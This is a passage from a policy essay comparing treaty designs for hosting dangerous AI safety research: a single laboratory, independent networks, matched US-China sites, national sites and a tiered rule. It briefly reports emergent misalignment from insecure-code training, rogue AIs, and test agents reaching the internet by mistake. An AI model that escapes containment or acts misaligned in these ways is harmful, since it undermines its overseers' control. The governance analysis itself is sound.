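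MacAskill's project would own everything it invented and share the profits among its investors, but exempt research would produce little profit. Its valuable results would be warnings, tests and defences, some of which could also be weapons. If a model at the laboratory found a flaw in software that ran power stations, every member would want to repair it, but some might want to exploit it first. The treaty could require the laboratory to tell the software's maker immediately and all members at the same time. No member should be able to take model weights out of the laboratory.

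Members would also need a right to have the laboratory investigate their questions. A government that suspected a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen would not want to have to persuade its rivals before the model could be tested. The treaty could guarantee each member, or each group of smaller members, a share of the computing time. Other states could still veto a dangerous experiment, but they could not keep postponing a member's request by putting other work first.

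Money is unlikely to decide whether the great powers join. On the United Nations' current scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China 20%. At those rates, a laboratory that cost $1 billion a year would cost them about $220 million and $200 million, very little compared with what their companies spend on AI. It is harder to decide whether payment should buy votes, as it does in MacAskill's scheme. Most countries could never afford any influence under that arrangement, but without it the largest contributors might stop paying whenever they lost a vote. Members could pay several years in advance, so that no single government could close the laboratory by withholding its contribution.

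### If a member wants to leave

Few powerful states would sign a treaty they could never leave, but an easy exit would make every member less confident that the others will keep complying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

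A state leaving the AI laboratory might need less time, because its scientists would bring home years of experience and its data centres would already exist. If it could build a prohibited system in six months, three months' notice would be too short for the others to prepare. A year's notice might be enough if inspectors kept their access throughout and the departing state's scientists immediately lost access to the most sensitive projects. MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is written as an interim arrangement and requires permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first.

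The host might also want to leave. The International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, had its headquarters in Moscow. Russia decided to withdraw in 2010, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. Its work was fairly easy to move because it mainly managed grants. A laboratory full of dangerous models would be much harder to move, especially if the departing host wanted to keep them. The treaty could require the host to let inspectors remove or destroy the models before its withdrawal took effect, but the host could still refuse to let them.

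## Would a few sites work better than one?

If the host of the only laboratory left the treaty, exempt research would either stop or continue under that host's control. With a second site in another country, scientists could carry on there. Negotiators could spread the research in at least four ways:

- a small network of independent laboratories
- a pair of matched sites in rival countries
- one declared site in each country
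- a central laboratory for the most dangerous experiments, with national laboratories doing the rest.

Under each design, certain experiments would remain illegal outside the sites listed in the treaty. The designs differ mainly in how many sites there are and who controls them.

### A network of independent laboratories

MAGIC's fallback is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each of which would set its own scientific direction. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the idea in one sentence, cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warn that it would make security and control harder.

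*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) describes such a network in more detail. Nonprofit laboratories in several democracies would work on the same problem and share their results only with one another. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, which would be barred from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power.

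Bengio wants these laboratories to build AI systems that could defend people against "rogue" AIs with harmful goals. He expects these systems to need more intelligence than the rogue AIs, so a treaty like MIRI's would forbid much of the work. Exempt research could still be divided among several laboratories in the same way.

He gives three main reasons for having several laboratories. Independent groups try different approaches, no single government controls the most powerful AI, and if one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable to resist it. The last reason only holds if the laboratories share nearly all their progress. For exempt research, the risk of sharing that much would outweigh the benefit, because a thief who broke into the weakest laboratory could take everyone's work. Exempt-research laboratories don't need equally powerful models, so they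 could share findings and tests but keep each dangerous model in the laboratory that built it.

A treaty might list five laboratories and give each a fixed share of chips and several years' funding. Scientists whose idea didn't interest one director could take it to another, but they should not be able to do so after a refusal on safety grounds. If each laboratory had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, an applicant who tried all five would have a 41% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.9^5). One laboratory's safety refusal would therefore have to bind the others, at least until a joint panel had reviewed it.

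Membership is a bigger problem. Bengio's *NAIAC written statement* (2023), submitted to a US government advisory committee, suggests "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also calls for talks with China, but about common principles and standards. To reassure both the United States and China, a treaty would need a Chinese laboratory in the network or Chinese staff at the laboratories elsewhere.

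### What existing cooperation shows

Several governments already test AI models together. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes how, in Seoul in May 2024, the US Commerce Secretary launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced AI. China is not one of the network's ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

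The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates it to February 2025. The third covered AI agents. Its results came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

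*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third test and lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of private information. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. It passed if it left the password out or asked what to do. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 46% on average and the smaller one about 23%.

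The participants cared more about their methods than about these scores, and the methods had many problems. Two other models graded the agents' work and disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. People also disagreed about what counted as harm. In separate hacking tests led by Britain, a search of the records found signs of faulty test machines in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

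A network for exempt research would face the same difficulties. If a laboratory in Japan failed to reproduce a Canadian result, the cause might be a broken test machine or a different definition of failure. The way the participants divided the work is more encouraging. Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests, and institutes elsewhere checked translations and graded the answers. Scientists around the world could similarly design and grade experiments on a dangerous model kept in one building.

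But the joint tests differed greatly from exempt research. Participants used public tasks and, for fraud and leaks, simulated tools that could not do real damage. Nobody trained a model to be dangerous. The network has since moved towards measurement, and in December 2025 its members replaced "Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

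In 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first guide to good testing practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favoured publishing methods but withholding sensitive biological and hacking data. Exempt research would produce a lot of this data, and the members have not agreed on how to share it.

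Governments do some of the more dangerous testing alone. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the companies supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This testing is much closer to dangerous-capability research, but other countries don't take part in it.

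The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint of November 2025, written by Bengio and many others, proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. The Initiative estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It expects the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, more than most middle powers could keep paying alone.

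The partnership would have "a few core facilities", fewer than its members, so that each could gather enough good researchers. Members could spread the computing more widely. They would fund many small exploratory projects and only a few large training runs. Exempt research could use a similar layout, but the blueprint differs from exempt research even more than the joint tests do. It leaves out the United States and China, does not ban outside work, and aims to build the frontier models that MIRI's treaty would prohibit.

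### Two matched sites in rival countries

A treaty could allow one site in the United States and one in China, much as smallpox virus is kept at only two laboratories. Those laboratories are inspected every two years, but inspections that far apart would miss most of the AI research.

The two sites could have the same number of chips and the same security rules, and each host country could supply a third of the scientists at the other's site. A joint committee would approve the experiments. Both sites would keep copies of the important models and results, so a government that seized the site on its own soil would gain little that its rival did not already have.

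The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1987, when they signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors lived beside a former missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. Scher and colleagues point out that the inspectors could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the plants. That was enough for missiles, which are hard to smuggle out. But model weights fit on a drive in someone's pocket, so American and Chinese scientists would have to work inside each other's laboratories.

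Matched sites offer good protection if one host cheats, but much less if the two governments stop cooperating. If China expelled the American scientists, the United States would probably expel the Chinese ones. Each country would then have a well-equipped laboratory for dangerous research with no foreigners watching. Encrypting the models so that they needed both countries' keys would slow each country down, but the remaining staff would know how to make new models.

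The arrangement would suit the United States and China better than anyone else. Other countries might ask for a third site, or at least places on the joint committee. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments start more modestly, by using their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

### One declared site in each country

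A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would let every country have its own site. Each government would declare its site's address, chips and models, then admit international inspectors. In the United States, the obvious candidate would be CAISI. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding it into a "CAISI+" with secure computers for testing companies' unreleased models.

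A quota would work less well for computing than for nerve agent. Barnett judged eight H100 chips sufficient for many innovations. At full speed, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, more than the MIRI draft would allow for retraining an older model. A quota low enough to prevent research on more capable AI would also prevent much of the safety research.

Inspection would also take many skilled people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for monitoring data centres. AI research sites would probably need more, because the experiments keep changing. If forty countries each opened one site with five inspectors, the treaty body would have to find 200 people who were able to judge frontier research and willing to inspect it instead of doing it.

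The main weakness of this design is that a government could cheat at its own declared site. Exempt research at a second laboratory in the same country would be clearly illegal, but inspectors at the declared site would have to judge the purpose of the work, as they would under licensing. Governments would still find this design easiest to accept, because each would keep its own laboratory.

### Sending only the most dangerous experiments to the centre

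A tiered rule would keep the central laboratory for the experiments most worth guarding. National laboratories would do the rest under monitoring. Negotiators could sort proposals with three questions:

1. Will the experiment change a model's weights or connect a model to systems outside the test? If it will do neither, scientists may run it anywhere.
2. Could the finished model be more dangerous than any model the public can already download? Reviewers would assume so if the starting model beat the best downloadable one on agreed tests of hacking, biology or AI research. They would also assume so if the training data were meant to improve one of those skills. These experiments go to the centre.
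3. Will the training use more than 10^23 FLOP, or a method the treaty bans? If so, it also goes to the centre.

All other experiments that change weights or reach outside systems go to a monitored national laboratory.

The second question matters most, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can download. The 10^23 limit comes from the MIRI draft's rule for retraining older models. The answers don't depend on the scientists' motives, and inspectors could check most of them against the model, the data and the code.

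Here is how three experiments would fare:

| Experiment | Changes weights or reaches outside systems? | More dangerous than public models? | Over 10^23 FLOP or a banned method? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the institutes' fraud test with simulated tools | No | Not needed | Not needed | Anywhere |
| Retraining a downloadable model with 32 billion weights on insecure code | Yes | Probably not | No, about 6 × 10^17 FLOP | Monitored national laboratory |
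| Retraining a company's newest model on virology data to see how much it could help a terrorist | Yes | Yes | No, perhaps 10^21 FLOP | Central laboratory |

The virology experiment would use about 1% of the computing limit, so a rule based on computing alone would have left it in a national laboratory. Under the proposed rule, Betley and colleagues could have repeated the insecure-code experiment, which revealed emergent misalignment, on the open model at a national laboratory without joining the central queue. However, a cautious reviewer might classify flawed code as hacking data and send the experiment to the centre. The treaty would need worked examples that distinguish writing a flaw from learning to find and exploit one.

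Some experiments will produce results that nobody expected. If a national laboratory's model turned out more dangerous than expected, the staff would have to stop the experiment, disconnect the model and hand it over to the centre. The MIRI draft lets its technical body ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The tiered rule would need the same powers for much smaller experiments.

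Governments would also look for loopholes. A laboratory could split one large training run into twenty small ones, so reviewers should add up all the computing used on a model and its descendants. If a company published the weights of a powerful model, it would raise the public standard, and experiments once restricted to the centre could then move to national laboratories. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the standard when the ban began and requiring a vote to change it.

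The United States might still object. CAISI could keep testing models without changing their weights, but a company that wanted to retrain its newest model to remove the safeguards would have to do so at the centre. That would make the agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 less valuable.

### The designs compared

This table compares each design with a single facility that has a monopoly on exempt research. It assumes that the network's members include China and that the tiered rule's central laboratory is one site.

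| | Independent network | Matched pair | One site per country | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of cheating | About the same: few legal addresses, but more projects to judge | About the same: each rival has staff at both sites | Worse: a government can disguise forbidden work at its own site | Slightly worse: honest national laboratories may have misaligned models |
| Research diversity | Better: several directors choose projects and check one another's results | Slightly better: a second team can repeat experiments, but one committee approves them | Better: many governments fund different ideas | Better for most work, unchanged for the most dangerous |
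| Theft | Worse if all share their models, otherwise similar | Worse: two sites hold the same secrets | Much worse: security varies from country to country | About the same: the most valuable models stay at one site |
| Sabotage | Better: the other laboratories can continue | Better: one site can continue | Better: no single attack would stop all the work | Better for most work, but an attack could still stop the central experiments |
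| Political acceptability | Slightly better: several countries can be hosts | Better for the United States and China, worse for others | Best: every country keeps its own laboratory | Better: countries give up less research |

The conclusions about sabotage assume that the sites have no shared weakness, such as a common supplier of test environments. The News International's *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* covers OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026 that a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, had let OpenAI's agents reach the internet. Much the same had happened to Anthropic.

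The tiered rule looks like the best compromise. It gives most researchers more freedom than a single facility would, and is clearly worse only at detecting cheating. Its success depends on reviewers sorting experiments correctly. If they sent half of all proposals to the centre out of caution, the rule would restrict researchers about as much as a single facility would, with more paperwork.

### Which benefits need a single address?

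If the exempt research is allowed only at listed sites, finding it anywhere else is a clear sign of a violation. This would be true with several sites as well as with one. The sign becomes less clear if honest laboratories elsewhere may do similar work, as under the tiered rule, or if a government runs a listed site by itself.

Reassuring rivals depends on having mixed staff, which two or five sites could have as easily as one. A single organisation could also review publications and prevent needless duplication across all the sites.

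Everyday contact requires a shared workplace, but not necessarily a single one. According to the Oxford blueprint, a few core facilities would probably be enough. A single site has a stronger advantage in physical security, and it needs only one set of expensive equipment.

These advantages matter most for the few models that the tiered rule would send to the centre. If the United States and China could not agree on one host, they could build two matching central sites. If both sites kept every model, thieves would have two places to steal each one from. Dividing the models between the sites would limit what one theft could expose, but a host that seized its site would have models its rival lacked.
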